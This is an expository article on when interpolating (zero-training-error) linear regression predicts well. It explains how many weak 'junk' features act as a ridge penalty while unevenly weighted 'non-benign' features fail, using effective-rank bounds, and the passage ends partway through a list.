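# Junk features and non-benign features: when overfitting in high-dimensional regression is harmless

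## Regression with more features than observations

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of measured quantities, the features. A hospital might predict blood pressure from age, body weight and a panel of blood tests, estimating the coefficients (the weights in the sum) from patients whose blood pressure it already knows. Textbook treatments assume many more patients than features. With a few hundred patients and thousands of genetic markers, there are more features than patients, and the regression can reproduce every recorded blood pressure exactly, including the measurement error.

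Such an exact fit is called interpolation. Statisticians long took it as a sign of trouble, since a rule that reproduces the errors in old data ought to do badly on new data. Then experiments found neural networks that fitted noisy labels exactly and still predicted well, and linear regression proved capable of the same. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, survey this work and date most of the foundational results on linear models to between 2018 and 2022. An advantage of the linear case is that the error can be calculated. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes rigorous results for linear regression and a few related models, and a general theory that is still incomplete.

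Fitting the training data exactly can be harmless or can ruin a linear regression's predictions, depending mainly on how the total variance is split among the features.

### The model and its errors

Take n observations with d features each. Write x for the feature vector of one observation and y for its label. The linear model assumes

y = w*·x + noise,

where w* is a fixed, unknown coefficient vector, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add", and the noise is a random number with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. Features have mean zero throughout. Stacking the n feature vectors as rows gives a matrix X, and stacking the labels gives a column Y.

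The training error of a coefficient vector w is its average squared miss on the observations at hand, ‖Y − Xw‖²/n. The test error is the expected squared miss on a new observation from the same distribution. Because the noise in a new label is independent of everything else, the test error splits into two parts:

test error = σ² + (w − w*)'Σ(w − w*).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and the prime denotes a transpose. If the features are uncorrelated, the second part is the sum over features of each feature's variance times the squared error in its coefficient.

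This formula gives two benchmarks. The Bayes error is the test error of the best linear predictor, which under the linear model is w*, so the Bayes error equals σ². The null error is the test error of always predicting zero, σ² + w*'Σw*. A useful predictor has a test error between the two, but a bad one can exceed the null error. This report includes the noise variance in the test error, whereas *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) and the lecture *Overparametrized models* (Montanari, 2025) subtract it, so that a perfect predictor has zero error.

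### Choosing among perfect fits

Suppose there is a single observation with features (1, 2) and label 5. Any coefficients with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it with zero training error, including (5, 0), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−95, 50), but they give very different predictions for the next observation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that, in general, zero training error does not determine a predictor, so some further rule has to select one interpolator.

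The usual rule is to take the shortest coefficient vector, the one with the smallest Euclidean length. In the example that is (1, 2), with squared length 5, against 25 for (5, 0). This minimum-norm interpolator has a closed form, which Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, write as

ŵ = X'(XX')⁻¹Y.

The n by n matrix XX' contains the dot products between pairs of observations. It is invertible if no observation's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, which is practically certain for continuous data with d ≥ n.

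Nobody has to impose the minimum-norm rule by hand, because gradient descent obeys it automatically when it starts from zero. Gradient descent lowers the training error by repeating the update

w ← w + tX'(Y − Xw)

with a small step size t. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof of where this ends up. Multiplying X' by any column produces a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, so a run that starts at zero never leaves the set of such sums. If t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of X'X, the updates converge to a least-squares solution, which for d > n is an interpolator. Any other interpolator differs from this one by a vector v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every training feature vector, so adding it increases the squared length by ‖v‖². The end point is therefore the shortest interpolator there is.

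In the small example, where a run ends depends on where it starts. From (0, 0), every step goes along the direction (1, 2), and the run stops at (1, 2). A run that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), which fits just as well but has twice the squared length.

### Why feature variances matter

In ordinary least squares with few features, changing the units of a feature changes its coefficient but not the predictions. In minimum-norm interpolation, it can also change the predictions. In the example above, the first feature contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the fitted label and the second contributes 2 × 2 = 4. If the second feature is halved, the observation becomes (1, 1), the shortest exact fit becomes (2.5, 2.5), and each feature contributes 2.5. A feature's share of the label is proportional to the square of its value, because a feature with a larger value needs a smaller coefficient to contribute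 the same amount.

A feature's variance also determines how much an error in its coefficient adds to the test error. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.0025. An error of 1 in the first coefficient adds 1 to the test error, while the same error in the second adds only 0.0025. The second coefficient would have to be off by 20 to add 1. So a weak feature contributes little to the fit, and an error in its coefficient adds little to the test error. The combined effect of a few thousand weak features is much less obvious.

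For correlated features, the relevant quantities are the variances along the principal directions of the data. If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which both rise together and 0.2 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the full list of eigenvalues is called the covariance spectrum. For uncorrelated features, the spectrum is the list of their variances. Hastie and colleagues show that the test error depends on both the spectrum and whether the true coefficients w* point along the high-variance directions.

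### The ridge path

Ridge regression is the standard alternative to fitting exactly. It minimises

‖Y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where the penalty λ > 0 sets the cost of long coefficient vectors. (Hastie and colleagues divide the first term by n, so their penalty has to be multiplied by n to match this one.) The solution is X'(XX' + λI)⁻¹Y, where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero in this expression gives back the minimum-norm interpolator. At the other extreme, a huge λ pushes all coefficients towards zero and the test error towards the null error. In the one-observation example the ridge solution is (5, 10)/(5 + λ), which slides from (0, 0) to (1, 2) as λ falls.

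The ridge path is the family of solutions between those two ends. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) plots test error along this path against the logarithm of λ, with horizontal lines marking the null and Bayes errors.

According to classical statistics, the test error along this path is U-shaped. The argument, as Dar and colleagues present it, splits the expected test error into three parts. The squared bias measures how far the average fit, over many possible training sets, is from the best predictor. The variance measures how much the fit changes from one training set to another. The third part is the noise in the new label, which no predictor can remove. With a heavy penalty, the fit hardly responds to the data, so the variance is small and the bias is large. As the penalty is relaxed, the fit first captures the signal, and the error falls. With further relaxation,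 the fit captures more and more noise, and the error rises again.

Tuned ridge is the solution at the bottom of the U-shaped test error curve. Analysts cannot observe the test error directly, so they usually choose λ by cross-validation, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents as the standard method. They split the data into K parts, fit on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, repeat this for each part, and keep the λ with the lowest average error. In the classical picture, the interpolator is at the far end of the curve's rising arm, so it should predict poorly.

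With fewer features than observations, the bias disappears as λ goes to zero, but when d exceeds n, some of it remains even at λ = 0. This is because the n training vectors span only n of the d dimensions, and the minimum-norm interpolator has no component in the rest, even if w* does.

A different curve, double descent, appears when the analyst varies the number of features instead of the penalty, fitting ordinary least squares while d is below n and the minimum-norm interpolator once d is above it. In many problems the test error first falls, then rises sharply around d = n, then falls again. Dar and colleagues trace the peak to a matrix inversion. Near d = n the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of X'X can come close to zero, and inverting it magnifies the noise. Hastie and colleagues derive the curve for isotropic features, meaning uncorrelated features of equal variance, here 1. With γ = d/n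 and both d and n large, the error in excess of the Bayes error approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and ‖w*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1. Both expressions diverge at γ = 1. Beyond it the noise term shrinks, because more features allow an exact fit with a smaller norm, while the signal term grows until the predictor has lost the signal altogether. The second descent therefore doesn't guarantee a good predictor, and in this isotropic model the error is lowest where d < n. In the experiments of *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), on synthetic and real data, a small ridge penalty removes the peak.

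### Three feature designs

The comparison used throughout the rest of the subject comes from Zhou, Koehler, Sur, Sutherland and Srebro (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They simulate regressions with 300 observations and uncorrelated features, using three different lists of feature variances.

| Design | Observations (n) | Features (d) | Variances of features 1–3 | Variance of each later feature | Combined variance of the later features |
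|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 300 | 350 | 1 | 1 | 347 |
| Junk | 300 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 7.49 |
| Non-benign | 300 | 3,000 | 1 | 1/k² for feature k | 0.28 |

In the basic version, w* is 1.5 on the first feature and zero on all the others, and the noise variance is 0.5. The Bayes error is therefore 0.5, and the null error is 1.5² × 1 + 0.5 = 2.75. Features 2 and 3 are strong but do not affect the label. They do affect it in a second, misspecified version, where the label also has a curved trend and the size of its noise depends on feature 3.

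The isotropic design has only slightly more features than observations, so it is close to the double-descent peak, where interpolation should perform badly according to the formula above. The other two designs have ten features per observation and are far from the peak.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro used the term "junk features" in 2020 for a large block of irrelevant features, all with the same small variance, alongside a few features that determine the label. The 2022 paper uses both "harmful" and "non-benign" for the features in the third design. "Non-benign" refers to benign overfitting, in which an interpolator is consistent, meaning that its test error converges to the Bayes error as the sample grows. Consistency is a property of a sequence of problems with growing n, so a simulation at n = 300 can only show how close the error comes to 0.5.

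It comes near 0.5 in the junk design and stays well above it in the non-benign design. This seems odd, because the two designs have the same number of observations and features, the same three strong features, the same signal and the same noise, and the interpolator fits every training label exactly in both. The non-benign features even seem safer, since their combined variance is about 26 times smaller than that of the junk features. Only features 4 to 19 have a larger variance than a junk feature. Feature 20 has the same variance, and the remaining 2,980 have smaller variances, most of them far smaller.

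The two designs divide that variance differently. Any ten junk features hold about a third of one percent of the junk features' total variance, while in the non-benign design, features 4 to 13 hold roughly 74 percent of the total variance outside the three strong features. Interpolation succeeds with the even division and fails with the uneven one. The success is easier to explain, because the weak features in the junk design together act almost exactly like a ridge penalty on the strong ones.

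## Exact calculation: junk features act as a ridge penalty

In one limiting case, minimum-norm interpolation with junk features gives exactly the same predictions as ridge regression without them. Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed a setting in which a few lines of algebra prove this. Each observation has d_S signal features with variance 1 and d_J junk features with variance τ/d_J. All the features are independent and Gaussian, and only the signal features affect the label. The combined variance of the junk features, τ (tau), stays fixed as d_J grows, so adding junk features makes each one weaker.

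### From junk features to a penalty

Split the feature matrix X into a block X_S for the signal features and a block X_J for the junk. The matrix XX' in the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator is then a sum of two matrices:

XX' = X_S X_S' + X_J X_J'.

Each diagonal entry of the junk matrix X_J X_J' is the squared length of one observation's junk vector. It adds up d_J squares, each with mean τ/d_J, so its mean is τ, and its standard deviation is τ√(2/d_J). Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different observations' junk vectors, with mean zero and standard deviation τ/√d_J. Both standard deviations shrink to zero as d_J grows. For any fixed n, the law of large numbers therefore gives

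X_J X_J' → τI.

In geometric terms, the n junk vectors all approach the same length and become perpendicular to one another.

The interpolator's coefficients on the signal features are X_S'(XX')⁻¹Y. Replacing the junk matrix by its limit turns this into

X_S'(X_S X_S' + τI)⁻¹Y,

which is the ridge solution on the signal features alone, with penalty τ.

The coefficients on the junk features also contribute to the predictions, but this contribution tends to zero as d_J grows. For a new observation, it depends on the dot products between that observation's junk vector and the junk vectors of the n training observations, each of which has standard deviation τ/√d_J. Zhou and colleagues conclude that for every n the expected test error of the interpolator converges to that of ridge regression with penalty τ.

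The interpolator and this ridge regression make the same predictions on new observations. They differ only on the training observations, where the junk features fit the ridge regression's residuals, so the interpolator matches the labels exactly.

### The shifted penalty

Now suppose the analyst runs ridge regression on all the features, junk included, with an explicit penalty λ. This adds λI inside the same inverse, so the signal coefficients converge to

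X_S'(X_S X_S' + (λ + τ)I)⁻¹Y.

The contribution of the junk coefficients to new predictions vanishes as before, so the test error with junk features at penalty λ equals the test error without them at penalty λ + τ.

An example with a single signal feature shows what this does to the ridge path. Let its coefficient be 1.5 and the noise variance 0.5, as in the simulations of the three feature designs, and take n = 100 and τ = 10. At a total penalty κ, ridge regression multiplies the coefficient by about 100/(100 + κ), and the test error is approximately

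0.5 + 2.25 × (κ/(100 + κ))² + 0.5 × 100/(100 + κ)².

The middle term is the squared bias from shrinking the coefficient, and the last is the noise that gets into its estimate.

| Explicit penalty λ | Test error without junk | Total penalty with junk | Test error with junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.36 | 1,010 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 110 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 20 | 0.566 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 11 | 0.526 |
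| 0.1 | 0.505 | 10.1 | 0.523 |
| 0 | 0.505 | 10 | 0.523 |

The junk features supply a penalty of 10, so they have almost no effect when the explicit penalty is far above 10. When the explicit penalty is far below 10, changing it makes almost no difference. On a logarithmic axis, the curve with junk follows the original at large penalties, then flattens out at the original's height at τ as the explicit penalty decreases.

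The junk features help if the test error on the original curve rises steeply as the penalty falls below τ, because they prevent the analyst from choosing too small a penalty, but they hurt if the curve has its minimum below τ, because the analyst can no longer reach it. In the example, the minimum is below τ, at σ²/w*² = 0.22, but missing it raises the test error only from 0.505 to 0.523. The junk is harmless here but not useful, because with one coefficient to estimate from 100 observations, there was little overfitting to prevent.

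### Where the noise goes

An interpolator reproduces the noise in every training label, so the noise has to end up somewhere in the coefficients. Write rᵢ for the residual of training observation i in the ridge fit, that is, its label minus the ridge prediction. In the limit, the junk coefficient vector is

(r₁ × junk vector of observation 1 + … + rₙ × junk vector of observation n)/τ.

The interpolator stores each residual along the junk vector of its own observation. The junk vector of training observation i has a dot product of τ with itself and nearly zero with the others, so the junk features contribute rᵢ to the prediction for that observation, which makes the fit exact. A new observation's junk vector is nearly perpendicular to all n training junk vectors, so its prediction picks up only a small random mixture of the residuals.

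The size of that mixture follows from the length of the coefficient vector. The squared length of the junk coefficients is about the sum of the squared residuals divided by τ, or roughly nσ²/τ. Each junk feature has variance τ/d_J, so these coefficients add about

(τ/d_J) × nσ²/τ = nσ²/d_J

to the test error. The τ cancels: weaker junk features need larger coefficients to fit the same noise, but errors in those coefficients cost proportionately less.

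With n = 100, τ = 10 and d_J = 10,000, the junk coefficients have a squared length of about 5, more than twice that of the true coefficient vector (2.25), but they add only 0.005 to the test error. The junk typically moves the prediction on a new observation by 0.07, compared with a typical training residual of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected squared length of the whole interpolator, which is about 7 here. This length grows without bound if n increases faster than τ, even though the test error then approaches the Bayes error, so a long coefficient vector does not by itself imply bad predictions.

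With only 200 junk features, the same formula gives a cost of 0.25, which is about half the true figure. The junk matrix is then too far from τI for the approximation to hold. Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén (2022), in *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features*, use a standard result on random matrices that gives the likely range of its eigenvalues, from τ(1 − √(n/d_J))² to τ(1 + √(n/d_J))². For 10,000 junk features, that is 8.1 to 12.1, reasonably close to 10. For 200, it is 0.9 to 29, and the small eigenvalues magnify the noise, as they do at the double-descent peak. If the junk features do all the fitting of the noise, the exact average cost is

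nσ²/(d_J − n − 1),

which is 0.505 for 200 junk features and 0.00505 for 10,000.

The following figures are approximate averages for the example, calculated from the same random-matrix formulas.

| | 200 junk features | 10,000 junk features | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each junk feature | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Share of the signal coefficient kept | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Squared bias | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
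| Noise in the signal coefficient | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Noise cost of the junk coefficients | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Test error | 1.01 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The signal coefficient shrinks less with 200 junk features than with 10,000, because the effective penalty at finite d_J is only about τ(1 − n/d_J), or 5 instead of 10. Nearly all of the damage is in the coefficients on features unrelated to the label, so the signal coefficient alone makes 200 junk features look better than 10,000.

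### When the scale is wrong

Zhou and colleagues prove that, for fixed d_S, the interpolator is consistent if the number of junk features goes to infinity for each n and τ/n then goes to zero as n grows.

If τ is comparable to n, the junk features shrink the signal coefficients substantially. When τ/n converges to a positive value g, the squared bias tends to (g/(1 + g))² times the squared length of w*. In the example, raising τ from 10 to 100 halves the signal coefficient and raises the squared bias from 0.019 to 0.56. Adding more junk features, however many, does not fix this if τ stays at 100.

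The same problem is worse if each junk feature keeps a fixed variance while their number grows, because τ is then proportional to d_J and increases without limit. The signal "bleeds" into the junk dimensions, as Zhou and colleagues put it, all the coefficients shrink towards zero, and the test error approaches the null error. If the variances fall faster than 1/d_J, the implicit penalty disappears and the length of the interpolator goes to infinity. Only variances proportional to 1/d_J keep that length finite and above zero.

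If d_J is comparable to n, the noise stays concentrated, as with the 200 junk features above. A different rule for choosing among the exact fits would not help much. Zhou and colleagues consider the best conceivable interpolator, the one an analyst could pick with full knowledge of the true coefficients and the covariance matrix. For d Gaussian features in total, its expected test error is

σ²(d − 1)/(d − 1 − n).

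With 201 features and 100 observations, this floor equals 2σ² = 1.00, and the minimum-norm interpolator is within about 0.01 of it. For the isotropic design with 300 observations and 350 features, the floor is 3.56. The null error is 2.75, so every interpolator does worse on average than always predicting zero. Increasing the number of features to 3,000 lowers the floor to 0.556.

The lower bound applies only to interpolators, which are methods that fit the training data exactly. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, does not interpolate. It can be consistent when the true coefficient vector is sparse and d grows in proportion to n, a regime where no interpolator can be consistent.

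The floor does not depend on the covariance matrix, so it is the same for the junk and non-benign designs. Harmless interpolation with Gaussian features requires many more features than observations, but this requirement can't explain why one design succeeds and the other fails.

### Adding noise columns on purpose

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, prove that an analyst can produce a ridge penalty on any data set by adding junk features. The analyst appends q columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance λ/q, fits the minimum-norm interpolator to the widened table, and keeps only the coefficients of the original columns. As q grows, these converge to the ridge coefficients with penalty λ. The proof uses the same law-of-large-numbers argument, but it assumes nothing about the distribution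 of the original features, and the added numbers need not be Gaussian. The predictions also converge to the ridge predictions if the analyst keeps all the coefficients and draws fresh random numbers for each new observation.

Kobak and colleagues ran a simulation with 64 observations and 50 weakly correlated features, few enough observations per feature that ordinary least squares overfits badly. The best ridge penalty was 31. When they added noise columns with a combined variance of 31, the test error first rose, peaking as the total number of columns approached 64, and then fell. About 200 noise columns were enough to bring it very close to the error of tuned ridge. It converged somewhat more slowly when they kept the noise coefficients in the predictor, because the noise in those coefficients adds to the test error.

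They then gave each added column a fixed variance of 1. The number of columns now sets the strength of the penalty, and test error is lowest at a particular number. Adding more columns than that shrinks the coefficients too much, and the best explicit penalty becomes negative. This follows from the shifted-penalty formula, because if τ is already larger than the best total penalty, only a negative λ can bring λ + τ back down to it. In another of their simulations, with 64 observations and 1,000 correlated features whose strongest direction carried the signal, the best penalty was −150. The penalty can't be too negative, though, because the inverse blows up when the penalty is close to minus the smallest eigenvalue of XX'.

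Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, repeated the experiment with 100 observations and 75 features, five of which affected the label. They set the combined variance of the noise columns to a penalty chosen by cross-validation. At every signal-to-noise ratio they tried, test error fell as they added noise columns.

They also extended the theorem to averages of many fits, each on a random subsample of the observations. In the limit, each fit becomes a ridge fit to its subsample. In a special case where the feature matrix is the identity, the average is equivalent to ridge regression on the full data with a larger penalty than in any single fit. For example, with λ = 1 and half the observations in each subsample, the equivalent penalty is 3.

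Most of the paper concerns averages of decision trees, for which it has no such equivalence, but the experiments there look similar. With 100 observations and five informative features, adding independent noise features kept lowering the test error at a low signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, up to 250 features, the most tested. At a ratio of 0.14, they helped up to about 50 features and then began to hurt, and at 0.42 they clearly raised the error. A penalty is also most useful when the labels are noisiest.

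Mentch and Zhou warn that this effect can mislead analysts, who often judge a group of features by whether the model predicts better with them than without them. In one set of simulations at low signal-to-noise ratios, pure noise features came out as significant nearly 30 percent of the time in a test based on this comparison, against a nominal rate of 5 percent. The features improved the predictions, but only by regularising the model.

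The proofs above hold the number of observations fixed while the number of junk features goes to infinity. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, instead let the numbers of observations, strong features and weak features all grow in fixed proportions. Their formula gives the test error for a finite number of weak features per observation. In their example, the weak features are pure noise, and there are 1.5 strong features per observation, enough to interpolate the data on their own. As the share of weak features increases, with their variance tuned each time, the interpolator's test error converges to that of tuned ridge on the strong features. Choosing the variance of the noise features is the same task as choosing a ridge penalty, and the theory doesn't remove the need to do it.

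Noise can also play this role when it is added to existing features instead of forming separate ones. Li, Su and Sejdinovic (2021), in *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features*, study models that fit a linear regression to random nonlinear transformations of the inputs. They add noise to the transformed features and find that it makes interpolation benign if its size shrinks at a prescribed rate as the number of features grows. As with junk features, the result depends on how the noise scales, and the shape of its distribution matters little.

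### Fake features as strong as the real ones

In the work of Hellkvist and colleagues, the irrelevant features, which they call fake features, have the same variance as the real ones. The implicit penalty therefore grows with every feature added. Averaging over random data, they obtain an exact test error. If the model includes all the relevant features and has d > n + 1 features in total, it is

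σ² + nσ²/(d − n − 1) + (1 − n/d)‖w*‖².

This is the finite-sample counterpart of the isotropic formula behind double descent. As the number of fake features increases, the noise term falls, the signal term rises, and the test error approaches the null error.

Fake features can nevertheless improve the estimates of the real coefficients. One simulation has 200 observations, 100 real features, a noise variance of 100 and a total signal variance of 100. According to the formulas, the expected squared error in the real coefficients is 101 without fake features and 54 with 400 of them. But the predictions get worse. The test error in excess of σ² rises from 101 to 127, compared with 100 for always predicting zero. The extra error comes from the coefficients of the fake features, which affect the predictions but not the estimates of the real coefficients.

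Adding fake features also changes the best explicit penalty in opposite directions for the two measures. For the error in the real coefficients, the best penalty in this simulation drops from 100 without fake features to about zero with 500, so the fake features replace the penalty. For predictions, the best penalty rises with the number of fake features, as Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén (2022) found in *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features*. An error in the coefficient of a fake feature with variance 1 adds as much to the prediction error as the same error in a real one, and a larger penalty keeps noise out of the coefficients. With weak junk features, this added prediction error vanishes as their number grows, leaving only the shrinkage of the signal to tune.

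The second paper also bounds the test error, with high probability, for a single training set. The bound becomes very large near d = n unless the explicit penalty is large or there are enough fake features to move the model away from that point. In the simulations, adding more than 1,000 fake features gave the lowest error when the explicit penalty was small or zero, but the fewest fake features did best when the penalty was large enough.

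For interpolation, adding more fake features lowers the error only by bringing the predictions closer to zero. Half of the signal in these simulations came from relevant features missing from the model, which act as additional noise. The effective noise variance was therefore 200, while the signal variance in the included features was 100. With those values, the exact formula for interpolation gives an error above the null error for any number of fake features.

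### How far the limit reaches

The junk-feature limit sends d_J to infinity before n, so it does not determine how fast d_J must grow with n. In the simulated junk design, with ten features per observation, the eigenvalues of the junk matrix range from roughly 0.47τ to 1.73τ. The ridge equivalence is a fair approximation at that ratio, but the junk coefficients still add some prediction error because of noise, and the limit does not determine how much.

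The calculation also relies on all the junk features having the same variance. Small differences would matter little, because the law of large numbers still works when no small group of features dominates the sum. In the non-benign design, however, feature 4 alone holds 22 percent of the variance outside the three strong features. With 300 observations, it contributes a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue of about 19, while the average eigenvalue of the matrix for all the weaker features together is only 0.28. Adding more features with variances 1/k² does not correct this imbalance, because the later ones are too weak. The matrix therefore never approaches a multiple of the identity, and the weaker features do not act like a single ridge penalty. For covariance matrices between these two extremes, the outcome depends on how many directions share the remaining variance.

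## Theorems: which feature variances allow harmless interpolation

A count of the directions that share the remaining variance needs to give little weight to those with little variance. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) defined two such counts and used them to bound the interpolator's test error from above and below for any covariance matrix. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as the reason to expect benign overfitting in their junk design but not in their non-benign one.

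### Two ways to count directions

Order the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from largest to smallest, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, and cut the list after the first k. The first k directions form the strong part, and the rest form the tail. Write τₖ for the total variance of the tail. In the junk design with k = 3, this is the combined variance of the junk features, the same τ that acted as a ridge penalty. The two effective ranks of the tail are

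rₖ = τₖ / μₖ₊₁

Rₖ = τₖ² / (μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …).

If the tail's m directions have equal variance, both ranks equal m. Otherwise, both are smaller than m. The rank rₖ is the tail's total variance divided by its largest variance, while Rₖ also depends on how the variance is spread across the other directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that rₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ rₖ².

The effective ranks depend strongly on the cut-off k. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and a hundred others have variance 0.01 each. With no cut (k = 0), the effective ranks are 2 and about 4, because the first direction holds half of the variance. With the cut after the first direction (k = 1), both ranks are 100.

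### The bounds

Bartlett and colleagues choose the cut-off with the smaller rank. Their k* is the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the part of the excess test error (test error minus Bayes error) that comes from noise lies between two constant multiples of

σ²(k*/n + n/R),

where R is the value of Rₖ at k = k*. If k* is larger than that, or no such k exists, the expected excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ², whatever the true coefficients are.

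The bound on the part that comes from the signal is less sharp. When r₀ is below n, it is a constant times ‖w*‖²μ₁√(r₀/n), plus a term that depends on the desired confidence level. For this part, Bartlett and colleagues have a lower bound only for the worst case. If r₀ is much larger than n log r₀, then for any given length there is a coefficient vector of that length for which the interpolator predicts badly with probability at least a quarter. For other coefficient vectors, the loss may be much smaller.

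The theorem requires the features to be linear mixtures of independent variables with tails about as light as a Gaussian's, and the average label to be a linear function of the features.

### Where the two noise terms come from

Let zᵢ be the column of n training values along principal direction i, scaled to variance 1. Then

XX' = μ₁z₁z₁' + μ₂z₂z₂' + ….

The tail terms of this sum form a matrix whose average eigenvalue is about τₖ. The largest tail direction contributes an eigenvalue of about nμₖ₊₁. If τₖ is well above nμₖ₊₁, no single direction dominates the matrix, and Bartlett and colleagues show that its n eigenvalues are all within a constant factor of each other. This is why the cut-off rule compares rₖ with n. Beyond the cut-off, the tail acts roughly like a ridge penalty of size τₖ, though less exactly than a very large number of identical junk features would.

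Now treat the tail matrix as exactly τₖI. The noise in the estimated coefficient of direction i then adds about

(σ²/n) × (nμᵢ/(nμᵢ + τₖ))²

to the test error. In a strong direction, nμᵢ is much larger than τₖ, so the squared fraction is close to 1 and the cost is σ²/n, the usual price of estimating one coefficient from n observations. The k strong directions together cost σ²k/n. In a tail direction, the fraction is about nμᵢ/τₖ, so the cost is σ²nμᵢ²/τₖ². Adding this up over the tail gives σ²n/Rₖ. For d_J identical junk features, Rₖ = d_J, and the formula reduces to the cost nσ²/d_J found for the junk coefficients earlier.

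The full proof replaces these approximations with inequalities. It removes one direction at a time from XX', which makes the remaining matrix independent of zᵢ, and bounds each direction's contribution separately. The upper and lower bounds contain the same terms.

### Three conditions for consistency

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, put the requirements in a form that is easier to check. With Gaussian features, the minimum-norm interpolator is consistent if one can choose a cut-off k for each n such that, as n grows,

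k/n → 0, ‖w*‖²τₖ/n → 0 and n/Rₖ → 0.

If k/n stays bounded away from zero as n grows, the regression must estimate a number of strong coefficients proportional to the number of observations, so the ordinary estimation error does not go to zero.

The condition on ‖w*‖²τₖ/n preserves the signal. For a w* of fixed length, it keeps the implicit penalty τₖ small compared with n. It also limits how much signal the tail can hold.

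If n/Rₖ does not go to zero, the fit spreads the noise over too few directions. Their coefficients are then noisy enough to worsen predictions on new observations.

These conditions allow any cut-off, whereas Bartlett and colleagues prescribe k*. Koehler and colleagues show that this makes no difference to consistency when the length of w* stays fixed. If some cut-off meets the three conditions, there is also one that meets them with rₖ/n going to infinity. More importantly, the signal condition of Bartlett and colleagues uses the total variance of all the features instead of the variance of the tail. Their upper bound would therefore not go to zero if a single feature had variance n, although one very strong feature is easy to learn. Koehler and colleagues prove only that the conditions are sufficient, but the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues shows that the two noise terms have to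 vanish.

### The two large designs

For the junk and non-benign designs, the natural cut is after feature 3. The quantities below use n = 300 and ‖w*‖² = 2.25.

| Cut after feature 3 | Junk | Non-benign |
|---|---|---|
| Tail variance τ₃ | 7.49 | 0.283 |
| r₃ | 2,997 | 4.5 |
| R₃ | 2,997 | 10.7 |
| k/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ‖w*‖²τ₃/n | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| n/R₃ | 0.10 | 28 |

The non-benign design does better on the signal condition because its tail has so little variance that it hardly shrinks the estimated signal. But it fails the condition on n/R₃, because its 2,997 tail features act like only about 11 features of equal variance, too few to absorb the noise in 300 observations.

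If the sample grew while the junk design kept ten features per observation, n/R₃ would stay at about 0.10 and the test error would settle somewhat above the Bayes error. Consistency requires the number of junk features to grow faster than n.

The theorems do not predict the error at n = 300. Bartlett and colleagues leave their constants unspecified. Koehler and colleagues prove that their constant is at most 66, but with that value and three strong features, their finite-sample guarantee applies only above 30,000 observations. So 28 is not an estimate of the non-benign design's excess error, which is far smaller. A value that large mainly means that the cut after feature 3 is in the wrong place, because feature 4 and many after it are still too strong to act as part of a penalty.

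### Why no other cut-off works for 1/k²

Moving the cut-off further down the list puts more features into the strong part and leaves a tail with more even variances. For variances of 1/k², the sum beyond feature k is about 1/k, and the sum of the squared variances is about 1/(3k³). Therefore

Rₖ ≈ (1/k)² / (1/(3k³)) = 3k.

The product of k/n and n/Rₖ is then about 1/3 wherever the cut is, so the two cannot both be small. A later cut reduces the error from the tail but increases the error from the strong part. In the simulated design, which stops at 3,000 features, the exact values are slightly worse than the approximation.

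| Cut-off k | Rₖ | k/n | n/Rₖ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 30 | 90 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 282 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| 170 | 455 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| 300 | 731 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.41 |

The sum never falls below about 1.2, compared with 0.11 for the junk design. The rule for k* leads to the same conclusion, because the rank rₖ first reaches 300 at about k = 337, where the strong part has more directions than there are observations.

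More data would not help either. The approximation Rₖ ≈ 3k does not depend on n, so the smallest achievable sum stays above 1 at any sample size. Each new observation adds noise to absorb and also makes another direction strong enough to pick up that noise.

### Adding an explicit penalty

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, extend the bounds to ridge regression and replace the rough bound on the signal part by a much more detailed one. With a penalty λ, the excess error is at most a constant multiple of the sum of three terms:

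- the signal variance in the tail, that is, the sum of μᵢwᵢ*² over i > k
- ((λ + τₖ)/n)² times the sum of wᵢ*²/μᵢ over i ≤ k
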